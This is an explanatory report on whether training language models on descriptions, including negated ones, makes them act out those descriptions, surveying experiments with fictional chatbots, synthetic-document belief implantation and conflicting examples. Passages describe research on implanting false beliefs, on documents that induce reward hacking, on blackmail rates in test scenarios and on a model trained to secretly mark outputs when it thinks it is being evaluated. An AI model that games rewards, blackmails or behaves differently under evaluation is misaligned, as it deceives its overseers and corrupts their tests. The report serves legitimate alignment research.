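# Whether language models act on training documents that say what an AI system does not do

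## How a model can act on a description it no longer sees

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them on very large collections of text, which include news stories, product pages, research papers and fiction about chatbots. Since 2023, several research groups have studied whether training a model on descriptions of an AI system is enough to make it behave like that system.

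In an early example, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave a model further training on sentences about an invented chatbot, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". They then gave the model a question in English and marked the reply as Pangolin's, without mentioning German in the prompt. Under the right training conditions, the model could answer in German. If the training sentence had instead been "Pangolin never answers in German", a human reader would expect no German from Pangolin. It is much less clear what a model would do, because of how training works.

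### Next-token training and fine-tuning

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The result depends on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) inside the program. Training consists of going through existing text and shifting the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T it is

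L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability that the model assigns.

In the Pangolin example, with made-up numbers, the model might give "German" a probability of 1% after "The Pangolin chatbot answers in" before training, which adds about 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, the contribution falls to about 0.1. Training on "The Pangolin chatbot never answers in German" lowers the loss in the same way, by raising the probability of "never" after "The Pangolin chatbot" and of "German" after "The Pangolin chatbot never answers in". Neither change seems to be about how to reply to a question on the weather.

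Developers first run this procedure on a very large, varied body of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and it can use the same loss. Developers also put a pretrained model through later stages, together called post-training, to turn it into an assistant that answers questions instead of only continuing documents.

### A text in the prompt and a text met in training

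A model computes each next token from the text in its context window, which contains the prompt (the text the model receives when someone uses it) and whatever the model has written so far. A description in the prompt is therefore an input to every word of the reply, but it does not change the model's weights, and its influence ends when the text leaves the window. Training on a description does change the weights, and only those changes remain when someone later asks the model a question.

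Berglund and colleagues point out that a model can reply in German because the prompt tells it to, or because the prompt matches a training example word for word and the model only has to reproduce a memorised answer. They were interested in a third case, in which the prompt mentions an assistant made by "Latent AI", a fictitious company. One training document links Latent AI to Pangolin, and another, which shares no keyword with the prompt, links Pangolin to German.

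Testing a model with information in its prompt costs far less than training it on that information, but models handle the information differently in the two cases. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash usually used invented facts more flexibly when they were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. One dataset described fictional celebrities in single sentences, with the name before the description, and the test was to pick the right name given the description. The model got nearly every answer right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but scored near zero after plain fine-tuning because it always preferred names that had appeared at the end of training sentences. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger coherent body of knowledge, and the researchers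 could close much of it by adding model-written inferences to the training data.

Information learned in training withstands challenge better than information given in a prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, false facts either through a carefully chosen prompt or through fine-tuning on documents. They then told the model that its training had included something false and instructed it to answer from first principles. Agreement with the false fact dropped substantially in the prompted model and only slightly in the fine-tuned one, although facts that flatly contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up less well. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to write in line with whatever facts the prompt supplied.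 This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave way under repeated push-back more than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

If a chatbot follows the instruction "do not answer in German" in its prompt, that is little evidence of what training on "Pangolin never answers in German" would do. Testing that requires training a model on the sentence.

### From description to behaviour

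Out-of-context learning is the use of information that appears in a model's training documents but not in the prompt. Most of the literature calls it out-of-context *reasoning*, and definitions vary somewhat. Berglund and colleagues say it occurs when a training document influences a model's output on a prompt, and seeing how the two are related takes some understanding of both. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window. This report uses the broader term "learning" so that it does not have to decide how much reasoning each case involved.

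A description, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", is a sentence or document about how a system behaves that includes no example of the behaviour. A demonstration is a training example in which the system behaves that way, such as a question about the weather followed by the answer "Es ist sonnig".

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, make the difference precise by writing down two losses. Let c be a pointer to some instruction (here, the name Pangolin), s the text of the instruction, x an input and y the correct output. Then

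L_decl = −log p_θ(s | c)

L_exec = −log p_θ(y | c, x)

Training on descriptions lowers the declarative loss L_decl, so the model gets better at producing the sentence about Pangolin. Answering as Pangolin requires a low execution loss L_exec, which no training example measures. Cook and colleagues found in their experiments that learning to predict an instruction does not by itself give the model an incentive to learn the behaviour. When the behaviour does appear, it depends partly on the rest of the training data.

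In one version of an experiment with Python code, researchers trained models on the source code of 100 small functions together with worked examples of what the functions return, and then on the code of 100 other functions without examples. The models could afterwards work out results for the second group, though less reliably than with the code in the prompt. In one comparison, Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, learned about as much from a single piece of code as from 100 worked examples. The examples in the first stage had apparently taught the models a general link between instructions and behaviour, which they could then apply to new instructions. Ordinary pretraining text may well teach a looser link of the same sort, since writers often introduce a character as, for instance, a Frenchman and then have him speak French. This is a guess about pretraining that the Python experiments did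 not test.

For Pangolin, the step from description to behaviour is easy to see because the fine-tuning text contains no German. Berglund and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase their descriptions (one variant was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin") and checked by hand that no rephrasing contained an example of the task. At test time, the model must still answer the question in German. It has to have learned German in pretraining and the connection between Pangolin and German in fine-tuning. The model also may not write out its reasoning first, because it might begin by stating that Pangolin answers in German, which would put the description back in the context window.

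This evidence is limited because, as Berglund and colleagues acknowledge, the models had already been trained on German text. A behaviour with no examples anywhere in pretraining would be a harder test. The researchers also found that models recall a description more easily than they act on it. In an experiment on negation, then, a model that correctly answers "No" when asked whether Pangolin speaks German has shown only that it can recall the description.

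It is unclear when a model combines separate facts. Evans describes two possible mechanisms in the lecture slides *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*. The model may retrieve the facts separately and combine them while it computes its reply, or it may have already combined them during training and retrieve only the result. The two mechanisms can also work together.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

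A handful of short sentences is not much data for changing a model's behaviour, and real training data rarely looks like that. Many later experiments therefore use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many model-written documents that all support a chosen set of claims.

Slocum and colleagues use a representative procedure. They begin with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, academic papers or textbooks. It then proposes specific ideas within each type, writes the documents, and criticises and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune on the mixture with the next-token loss. They also put a marker at the start of each synthetic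 document and exclude the marker from the loss. Without the web pages and the marker, the fine-tuned model tends to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

The number of training documents can be large. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used documents to get a model to put a particular marker into its own outputs. The researchers started from 11 key facts, then generated 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. They generated between one and ten documents from each of the resulting 33,000 ideas.

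Researchers test the model without showing it the documents. One of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350. To see how widely the fine-tuned model applied the claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, where higher temperatures would shorten the life of the ovens. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the model mostly used the implanted claim in such practical tasks, even though they look nothing like the training articles. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents were key to this wider use, and more effective than simple paraphrases of the universe context.

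When the claims are about the model itself, or about the AI system it shares a name with, the same procedure can be used to change the model's behaviour by describing it. This also makes negation easy to study in principle, because a researcher can write a universe context in which an assistant never does a certain thing. Hu, Wright and colleagues did this for Anthropic's assistant Claude in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. In one of their two sets of documents, Claude never games the measure its developers use to score it, and in the other it often does.

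### What a negated description might do

A negated description describes something that a system does not do. Training a model on one, such as "Pangolin never answers in German", can have three outcomes. If the model then replies in German less often, it has enacted the description as a denial. If it replies in German as often as before, it has ignored the description. If it replies in German more often, it has enacted the description as affirmed, as though the word "never" were missing.

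Which of these happens matters in practice because developers now train their products on descriptions. Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about the values and conduct it intends for its assistant, which states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company fine-tunes models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. In test scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, a large set of such texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the texts was specifically about blackmail. The stories partly demonstrate good conduct as well as describe it, so the figure does not isolate the effect of descriptions alone. The method has also spread beyond the company's own products. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*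 (2026), for example, researchers fine-tune a model on documents describing a constitution's rules before any other step.

Rules for an assistant are often prohibitions. Kutasov and colleagues mention documents built on patterns such as "Empirically, Claude tends to be like X", and a developer can just as naturally write that Claude tends not to be like X. This works if models act on the sentence as a denial. If the sentence has no effect, the effort is wasted, and if models act as though it affirmed X, the developer has trained in the behaviour the document was meant to rule out.

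A model trained on documents about Claude also has to connect "Claude" with its own replies. The Pangolin test avoids this difficulty because the prompt supplies the assistant's name, or at least its maker's, and the model only has to continue in that role. Kutasov and colleagues found that the connection to Claude was incomplete after training, since a model's answers about what Claude thinks differed from its answers about what it thinks itself. A negated description could therefore fail to change behaviour because the model does not apply it to itself, regardless of how it interprets the "not".

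Developers' own documents are only one source of statements about what AI systems do not do. Berglund and colleagues note that pretraining data already includes papers, code and social media posts about how companies train and test language models. Public writing about AI systems also contains many denials. Help pages explain that an assistant does not remember earlier conversations or give legal advice, and chatbot transcripts posted online contain many statements by assistants that they have no feelings or opinions. The next-token loss applies to these sentences even though nobody wrote them to train a model.

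## The fictional chatbot experiments

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with an animal's name and one task. Pangolin answers in German, and Albatross answers questions incorrectly. Raccoon replies to an adjective with its antonym, and Aardvark to a country's name with its international calling code. Kakapo picks the name out of a text, Narwhal says whether a text is positive or negative, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

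The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, in four sizes up to 175 billion weights, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-1. These were base models, which had gone through pretraining but not post-training, so they did not consistently answer as an assistant. The usual test prompt gave the chatbot's name and an input, such as "What's the weather like?", then repeated the name with a colon for the model to continue. Each chatbot had 100 test inputs. Simple programs marked most of the replies, such as a language detector for Pangolin. The main result is the average accuracy across the seven tasks. A model can lose points by not doing the task or by lacking a fact it needs, such as the calling code for Zimbabwe.

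### Why one sentence was not enough

The first attempt used one sentence per chatbot. GPT-3-175B was fine-tuned on 300 identical copies of each sentence, for up to five passes through the data, and scored at most 6%, against 2% without fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed this small difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. One pass gave a better score than five, so the low scores were not due to too little repetition.

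They then replaced the 300 copies with 300 paraphrases, and accuracy rose to 17%. With the dataset size held fixed, the model beat the untrained baseline even when only a tenth of the descriptions were paraphrases. The researchers also tried adding demonstrations by three other chatbots, such as Barracuda, which answers in French. These could teach the model that a chatbot's description predicts its replies, much as the worked examples did in Cook and colleagues' Python experiments. The demonstrations made no difference when added to identical descriptions but helped considerably when added to paraphrases, with GPT-3-175B reaching 37% on the usual prompt.

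Berglund and colleagues do not establish why paraphrases matter so much. One plausible reason is that a model can get a low loss on 300 copies of a sentence by memorizing its exact wording, which is of little use when the prompt is a question about the weather. The link between Pangolin and German stays constant across 300 different sentences, so a change in the weights that lowers the loss on all of them is more likely to encode that link.

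Word order may be another reason paraphrasing helps. A model that has learned "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not become more likely to produce his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Paraphrasing mixes the orders, since some versions mention German before Pangolin. Order cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Out-of-context and out-of-scope* (Zühlke, Kudenko and Nejdl, 2026) kept only varied descriptions in which the name comes before the behaviour, and its models could still pick up the behaviour.

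The descriptions can work even when they are a minority of the training data. When Berglund and colleagues diluted them with ordinary web text, accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the mixture. Zühlke and colleagues diluted the descriptions much further, mixing 200 descriptions of a single assistant with 49,800 unrelated instructions and their answers. They fine-tuned four openly available models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, by training a small set of added weights. The models saw the data once, and it included no demonstrations by other chatbots. Six of the eight assistants came from the earlier study. The two new ones are named after video game characters. Freeman always responds with a physics formula, and GLaDOS with a cake recipe.

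Surprisingly, one description per 249 instructions can have an effect, which Zühlke and colleagues explain by the length of the texts. Their loss averages over the tokens in each text instead of summing them, so each token in a shorter text counts more. The descriptions average about 25 tokens. If an instruction with its answer has 250, each token of a description counts ten times as much as each token of the instruction and answer. This holds only where the training software averages within each text before averaging across texts, so the same mixture could have a weaker effect in a different set-up.

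### Recalling a description and acting on it

Average accuracy differed greatly between the tasks. The table gives Berglund and colleagues' results on the usual prompt, after training on 300 paraphrases per chatbot and on the demonstrations by other chatbots.

| Chatbot | Described task | GPT-3, smallest | GPT-3, 175B | LLaMA-1, 7B | LLaMA-1, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Say a fixed phrase | 60% | 100% | 76% | 98% |
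| Raccoon | Give the antonym | 0% | 70% | 51% | 31% |
| Aardvark | Give the calling code | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Give the sentiment | 10% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Kakapo | Extract the name | 0% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Quokka is the easiest case because its description contains the reply. The model only has to repeat a phrase it has read, so Zühlke and colleagues do not count the task as out-of-context reasoning. Raccoon and Aardvark are better evidence because their descriptions contain neither the antonyms nor the calling codes.

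Pangolin is the standard illustration of the effect, but it hardly works with this prompt, and GPT-3-175B never answered in German. The same family of models answered in German on most inputs in another version of the experiment with a differently worded prompt, so they could act on the description under some conditions. This matters for any test of negation, because a model that gives no German answers after reading "Pangolin answers in German" will probably give none after reading "Pangolin never answers in German" either. The second result would then not show whether the model had understood "never".

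To compare recall with action, Berglund and colleagues gave the models 50 new prompts about what a chatbot does and searched the replies for keywords. With enough data, even the smallest models reached the best possible score on recall, but their ability to act on the descriptions improved less. Recall requires a model to produce words it has seen together with the chatbot's name, while acting requires it to treat those words as a rule for its reply and follow it. For example, the researchers' marking instructions for Albatross tell the marker to treat as irrelevant a reply stating that Albatross "is programmed to respond with an incorrect 'Yes' or 'No' answer", which describes the behaviour instead of showing it. A keyword search would be a poor test for a negated description, because "Pangolin never answers in German" and "Pangolin answers in German" both contain "German".

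Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions they were trained on. With the usual prompt, average accuracy was 10% for the smallest GPT-3 model, then 14%, 29% and 37% as size increased. The researchers found a similar pattern with a separate set of tasks. Part of the improvement is unrelated to remembering descriptions, since small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt. Every model did better with the description in the prompt than when it had to remember it from training, and for GPT-3 this gap grew between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights.

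Performance also depends on the prompt's format. Berglund and colleagues tested five prompts on GPT-3-175B, and average accuracy ranged from 19% to 42%. The worst prompt imitated Python code. The best used the format of the demonstrations, in which a chatbot first notes which rule it must follow. This format can lead the model to restate the description in its context window. But the researchers found no significant overall advantage for prompts of this kind.

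Zühlke and colleagues studied the effect of prompt format. Their models showed the described behaviour more readily when the prompt was plain text, like the descriptions, than when it used the chat format of the instructions. For assistants whose behaviour does not depend on the input, open-ended prompts worked better than questions. In their example, a Mistral model trained on descriptions of Freeman was asked in chat format whether light is faster than sound. It discussed the two speeds as "the physics teacher" and gave no formula. When the prompt was only Freeman's name and a colon, the model began with "E=mc²". In both cases the researchers had replaced one letter of the name with a rare character, which they found could strengthen the association.

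These results show that a model can have a behaviour that does not appear in an ordinary conversation. They show less about how often the behaviour would appear, because for most prompts Zühlke and colleagues report the best result from four methods of choosing tokens. A bare name is also an ambiguous test because it resembles the start of a training sentence. A model might write a formula as a natural continuation of a text about Freeman without taking on his role. This ambiguity would matter more with a negated description, because the training text itself mentions the forbidden behaviour.

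The task is harder when the information is spread over two documents, as in the Latent AI example. To test this, Berglund and colleagues added 200 descriptions per chatbot that linked its name to a maker or to a feature such as a "64k-context window". The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged 9%. Scores were near zero on almost all tasks except German, where GPT-3 succeeded on most inputs with one wording of the prompt. The researchers regard this as real out-of-context reasoning despite the low average.

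A model can also infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. These were Pangolin, which replies in German, Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation containing German replies presented as its own, and asked for its name and how it behaves. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, compared with 49% when it had seen none.

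The starting figure of 49% is high because training on the descriptions had already made the model likely to give that name, but the rise still shows that the German replies affected its answer. GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of words beginning with vowels, however, and it did not recognise Albatross. GPT-4o mini failed with all three chatbots. Imran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's size may explain why it did better, but two models and one successful chatbot are not enough to establish that.

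### When descriptions conflict with examples

The training data in the chatbot experiments had no examples of Pangolin answering in any other language. Real training data often contains both descriptions and examples, and the two can conflict. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained models on examples that followed one pattern and added descriptions that predicted an exception to it.

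The first experiment used Llama-2 7B Chat, which had already been post-trained. In the examples, an assistant gave advice about broken objects, starting with "Sure", and refused to advise on ailing body parts, starting with "Sorry". The researchers included some body parts and objects only in descriptions, which said that chatbots should answer questions about half of them and refuse questions about the other half. A model that generalised only from the examples would refuse all questions about body parts, including those the descriptions said chatbots should answer.

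To isolate the effect of the descriptions, Meinke and Evans compared a model M trained on both kinds of text with a model D trained only on the examples. For a body part or object x, the effect is

DAE = s · [log(p_M(Sure | x) / p_M(Sorry | x)) − log(p_D(Sure | x) / p_D(Sorry | x))]

where s is +1 if the descriptions favour answering and −1 if they favour refusing. DAE stands for direction-adjusted effect. It is positive when the descriptions move the model in the direction they state, and its unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones.

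The average was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.36. The descriptions therefore had a detectable effect, but it was very small in practice. Meinke and Evans compare it to the probability of "Sure" rising from 1% to 3%, though a shift of 0.58 from 1% gives slightly less than 2%. Adding descriptions that correctly matched some of the examples, as evidence that the descriptions were reliable, did not increase the effect (0.42).

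In a second experiment, the models wrote short profiles of teachers. In the examples, 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women, or the reverse. For a few countries that did not appear in the examples, descriptions stated that almost all teachers were of one sex. These descriptions shifted the smallest GPT-3 by 0.31 nats and the largest by 0.52, although the largest has more than 400 times as many weights. They shifted Llama-2 7B by 1.46 nats and the larger Llama-2 13B by only 0.99. A shift of 0.52 raises a probability of 20% to about 30%, and a shift of 1.46 raises it to about 52%. A model that fully followed the descriptions would have reached nearly 90%.

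Meinke and Evans ran several tests of whether the models had only learned which words occur together. If "female" often appears near "Italy" in training, then "Italy" in the prompt could make "Female" more likely even if the model has not understood the sentence. In one test, they replaced "male" and "female" in the descriptions with "men", "women" and similar words, so the descriptions never contained the exact words used in the profiles. GPT-3-175B still shifted by 0.35. In another, they asked for a teacher from a capital city when the descriptions had mentioned only the country, and the same model shifted by 0.31. The effects were smaller than in the original test but mostly remained statistically significant. Simple word matching is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the tests do not rule out a looser association between a country and the idea of women.

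A third experiment, with weather reports, shows that the influence can be fragile. The examples became steadily rainier from January to October, and descriptions stated that November or December was almost entirely sunny or rainy. GPT-3-175B's predictions shifted by 0.34 nats, roughly the difference between a 20% and a 26% chance of rain. When the examples used alternating sunny and rainy years instead of months, the descriptions had no measurable effect.

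A developer who wants to rule out a behaviour might add a few hundred sentences saying that the assistant does not do it, but these may barely change its conduct if the training data also contains many examples of an assistant doing it. A small shift after training on negated descriptions would not by itself show that the model had misread the negation, because affirmative descriptions can also have small effects when the examples contradict them.

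### Descriptions followed by further training

A weak tendency can still have large consequences if later training strengthens it. Berglund and colleagues showed this in an experiment with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than a tenth of the dataset.

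Both models then had to say, in English prompts, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a short film review. The score for a reply y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

The first term runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more positive reviews. The second adds ten points if the reply is in German. No prompt mentioned this bonus or German, so a model could find it only by happening to reply in German.

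After 500 training steps, the models that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time, with an average score of 9.16. The models that had not read about Pangolin never found the bonus. They learned to write more positive reviews, and their scores levelled off at about 0.94. Each figure is an average over 50 runs.

The 88% figure reflects both the descriptions and the tenfold reward. The descriptions probably made a German reply likely enough that the model produced a few early on, and the reward then caused most of the increase. By the end, the model had also stopped relying on the descriptions, since it tended to answer in German even when playing other chatbots, though much less often. One of these was a version of Narwhal described as a Spanish speaker, and its rate of Spanish rose only from 0.01% to 0.15%.

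The design could detect small effects of negated descriptions. Suppose one model is trained on "Pangolin never answers in German" and another on nothing about Pangolin. If the first finds the bonus sooner, the denial has made German more likely, even if the change was too small to see in ordinary replies. Slower discovery would be harder to detect, because the comparison models never found the bonus.

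Imran and colleagues found a related effect with ordinary fine-tuning on examples. They trained GPT-4o in seven stages on replies in which the share of words starting with a vowel rose from 30–40% in the first stage to over 90% in the last. None of these examples mentioned Axolotl. A model previously trained on descriptions of Axolotl reached an average of 50% vowel-initial words after four stages, while a model without that training needed all seven. The descriptions had apparently made the behaviour easier to learn, although GPT-4o mini again showed no difference. For the first few stages, GPT-4o also called itself Axolotl more often than before, which suggests that it connected the new habit with the chatbot in the descriptions. This later became less frequent, possibly because the model was forgetting the descriptions.

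The most recent work in this line, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, combines training on synthetic documents with further training on answers. The researchers wanted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answer with a section sign (§) whenever it takes a prompt to be a test of AI systems. They fine-tuned the model on 164,470 documents (about 90 million tokens) describing a fictional company called Guild AI, whose X100 models have this habit. A line in the prompt calls the model an X100, which, like Pangolin's name, indicates which description applies to it.

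After this stage the model could produce the sign when it classified a prompt as a test. It also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether to use the sign, whereas the model in the Pangolin experiments had to reply without first writing out the rule. The researchers then trained the model on its own answers with this reasoning removed, keeping test answers that contained the sign and answers to ordinary users that did not. In a further stage, they trained it to prefer correct use of the sign over incorrect use.

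The published rates are for the model after all of these stages. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, it used the sign in 90.8% of its answers without an added prompt and in 99.7% when the prompt called it an X100. The original Qwen model used the sign in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset. The trained model was much less consistent on other datasets. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it used the sign in 5.0% of answers with the X100 prompt and in 94.3% when the prompt also said the conversation was an evaluation. The documents supplied the rule, and the model had begun to follow it before it saw any edited answers, but the published rates cannot be used to determine how much of the final behaviour came from the documents.

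The experiment does include a clear case of the model acting on a negation in its prompt. Telling the model that the conversation was not an evaluation cut the rate on MMLU from 99.7% to 0.1%, and to below 1% on every other dataset tested with that statement. Telling it that it was in deployment, meaning ordinary use, left the MMLU rate at 98.3%. This suggests that the model was responding to the denial, not just to the word "evaluation". A denial in the training documents might not have worked as well, because this one was in the prompt when the model responded.

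### Contrary tasks and denied opposites

The original chatbot experiments describe Albatross and Raccoon affirmatively, even though Albatross does the contrary of what a user wants and Raccoon replies "cold" to "hot". A model that follows the description "Respond to the input question incorrectly" will give more wrong answers. A negated description would be "Albatross never answers incorrectly", which should make wrong answers rarer. Raccoon's 70% shows that GPT-3 could apply its knowledge of opposites, and Albatross's 0% shows that it did not give wrong answers on this prompt. Neither figure measures how the model would respond to "never" or "not" in a description.

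ChatGPT could have introduced negations on its own when it paraphrased the descriptions. The researchers asked it for "much more varied sentences", with a change of phrasing and style, and discarded any that lacked certain required words, such as "German". This filter would have accepted "Pangolin never replies in anything but German", which contains a negation but still affirms the behaviour. None of the descriptions printed in the paper or its appendices is negated, but the paper prints only a handful of the 300 for each chatbot. Even if a few of the others were negated, the set as a whole would still overwhelmingly affirm the behaviour.

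The descriptions printed in the later chatbot studies are also affirmative. An example from Imran and colleagues, "Pangolin only ever replies in German", comes closest to a denial, since "only" excludes other languages, but it still describes something Pangolin does. Zühlke and colleagues reused the earlier descriptions for six assistants and wrote similar ones for Freeman and GLaDOS. The X100 rule is affirmative as well. A set of documents about when a model uses a sign could easily include sentences about when it leaves the sign out, but the published rates do not separate the effect of such sentences from that of the rest of the training.

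Meinke and Evans deliberately trained on denials. For the weather reports, they used 100 sentences stating that almost all days in a month were sunny and 100 stating that almost no days were rainy, with the reverse for rainy months. Similarly, some of their descriptions of teachers state that almost all teachers in a country are men, and others state that almost none are women. In the medical experiment, one of the instructions for writing descriptions calls for sentences saying that chatbots should "never agree to answer" questions on a topic. Mixing assertions and denials was a precaution against word matching, because it made "sunny" and "rainy" appear about equally often with the name of the month.

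The models moved in the intended direction after training on the mixture, which is some evidence about the denials. If the models had learned only which words occurred together, the two halves should have roughly cancelled out. At least one half must have had an effect beyond these word associations, but the results do not show which. The affirmative sentences might have had a strong effect and the denials none, or the denials might have had a small effect in the wrong direction that the affirmative sentences outweighed. Meinke and Evans did not train a separate model on each half, which would have distinguished these possibilities.

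The denials in the weather reports are also easier to use than the one about Pangolin. The reports had only two possible outcomes, so a month with almost no rain had to be sunny, and the other half of the descriptions said so directly. "Pangolin never answers in German" rules out one language but leaves all the others possible.

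## What a denial says and how to tell whether a model acts on it

A developer can use several different sentences to say that Pangolin does not answer in German. These sentences differ in how much they rule out, and a model could follow some of them without using the negation. The results of an experiment on negated descriptions therefore depend on how the descriptions are worded, which behaviour they deny and what the researchers compare them with.

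### Five ways to deny a behaviour

A bare denial only rules out a behaviour, as in "Pangolin never answers in German." A denial with a substitute also names a replacement, as in "Pangolin answers in English, never in German." A model trained on the second sentence could give fewer German answers just by acting on "answers in English", so the drop would be poor evidence that it had acted on "never in German".

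A contrary description has no separate negative word. In "Pangolin avoids German", the verb expresses the negative meaning. "Avoids" is slightly weaker than "never", since a chatbot that avoids German might still use it when a user insists.

A prohibition, such as "Pangolin must not answer in German", states a rule, which can be in force even if Pangolin often breaks it. A reader might even guess that someone wrote the rule because Pangolin kept answering in German. A model could therefore learn the rule correctly and still predict that Pangolin will answer in German.

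Labelling a claim as false leaves the affirmative sentence whole and adds a warning, as in "The following statement is false: Pangolin answers in German." Every word of the affirmative sentence still counts towards the training loss, and in a long document the warning may be several paragraphs away from the claim.

These sentences also differ in logical strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) distinguishes contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. Suppose "Pangolin answers in German" means that it always does. Labeling that sentence false asserts only its contradictory, that Pangolin does not always answer in German, and a single English reply would make this true. "Pangolin never answers in German" is a contrary and a much stronger claim. If the chatbot replies in German to 40% of questions,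 "always" and "never" are both false.

People tend to assume the stronger meaning even when the words allow the weaker one. They take "Mammals don't lay eggs" to be about all mammals, and would probably take "Pangolin does not answer in German" to mean that it never does. Whether a trained model also adopts the stronger meaning is an open question, so an experiment is easier to interpret if its bare denials contain "never".

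### How much a denial rules out

"Pangolin answers in German" identifies one language, while the bare denial leaves every other language open. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Paris isn't the capital of Spain" is generally less informative than "Paris is the capital of France".

Information theory lets us measure this difference in bits. Let b be the probability that a reply would be in German if nobody had described Pangolin. Learning for certain that the reply is in German provides −log₂ b bits of information, and learning for certain that it is not provides −log₂(1 − b) bits. If b is 1%, the affirmation provides 6.6 bits and the denial about 0.01. If b is 40%, the affirmation provides 1.3 bits and the denial 0.7. If b is 50%, each provides exactly one bit.

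A denial is therefore most useful when the behaviour it excludes was likely. It is also more useful when there are few alternatives, as with the sunny and rainy months in the weather reports. If the model knows that Pangolin speaks only German and English, ruling out German tells it that Pangolin answers in English, so a bare denial is as informative as one that names a substitute. Success with a bilingual chatbot would not show that a model could use "never" when dozens of other behaviours remain possible.

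### The floor problem

Language models almost never answer an English question in German. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, tested 12 models on prompts in 15 languages and checked the language of each line of the replies. Depending on the model, 98.5% to 100% of replies to English prompts were entirely in English, so no model could have used German in more than 1.5% of them.

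If a model trained on "Pangolin never answers in German" then gives no German answers to English questions, it may have acted on the sentence or ignored it. The result looks the same either way because the rate of German answers was already near zero. A very large test could in principle tell the two apart. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), distinguishing 1.5% from 0% takes about 500 questions for each group of models, compared with about 80 for distinguishing 40% from 20%. If the true baseline is 0.1%, it takes thousands.

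English questions, where the rate starts at 0%, can show an increase in the behavior but not a decrease. A rise to 10% would be easy to see and would reveal that the model does what the documents say it does not do. A study that uses these questions can therefore find that denials backfire or that nothing happens, but not that they work.

A fair test needs a behaviour with a moderate baseline rate, and for some models answering in German is one. In the tests by Marchisio and colleagues, Llama 2 70B answered German prompts entirely in German only 59% of the time, and Llama 3 70B only 31%, because both tended to switch to English. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same tendency in the smaller Llama3-8B. For many other models, the baseline is too high. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, for example, answered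 every German prompt in German, so an affirmation could not raise the rate, though a denial could still lower it.

An average of 59% can also be misleading. The model might always answer some prompts in German and the others in English, so that each prompt would be at 0% or 100% and only the average would be in the middle. Researchers can check for this by sampling several replies to each prompt before training.

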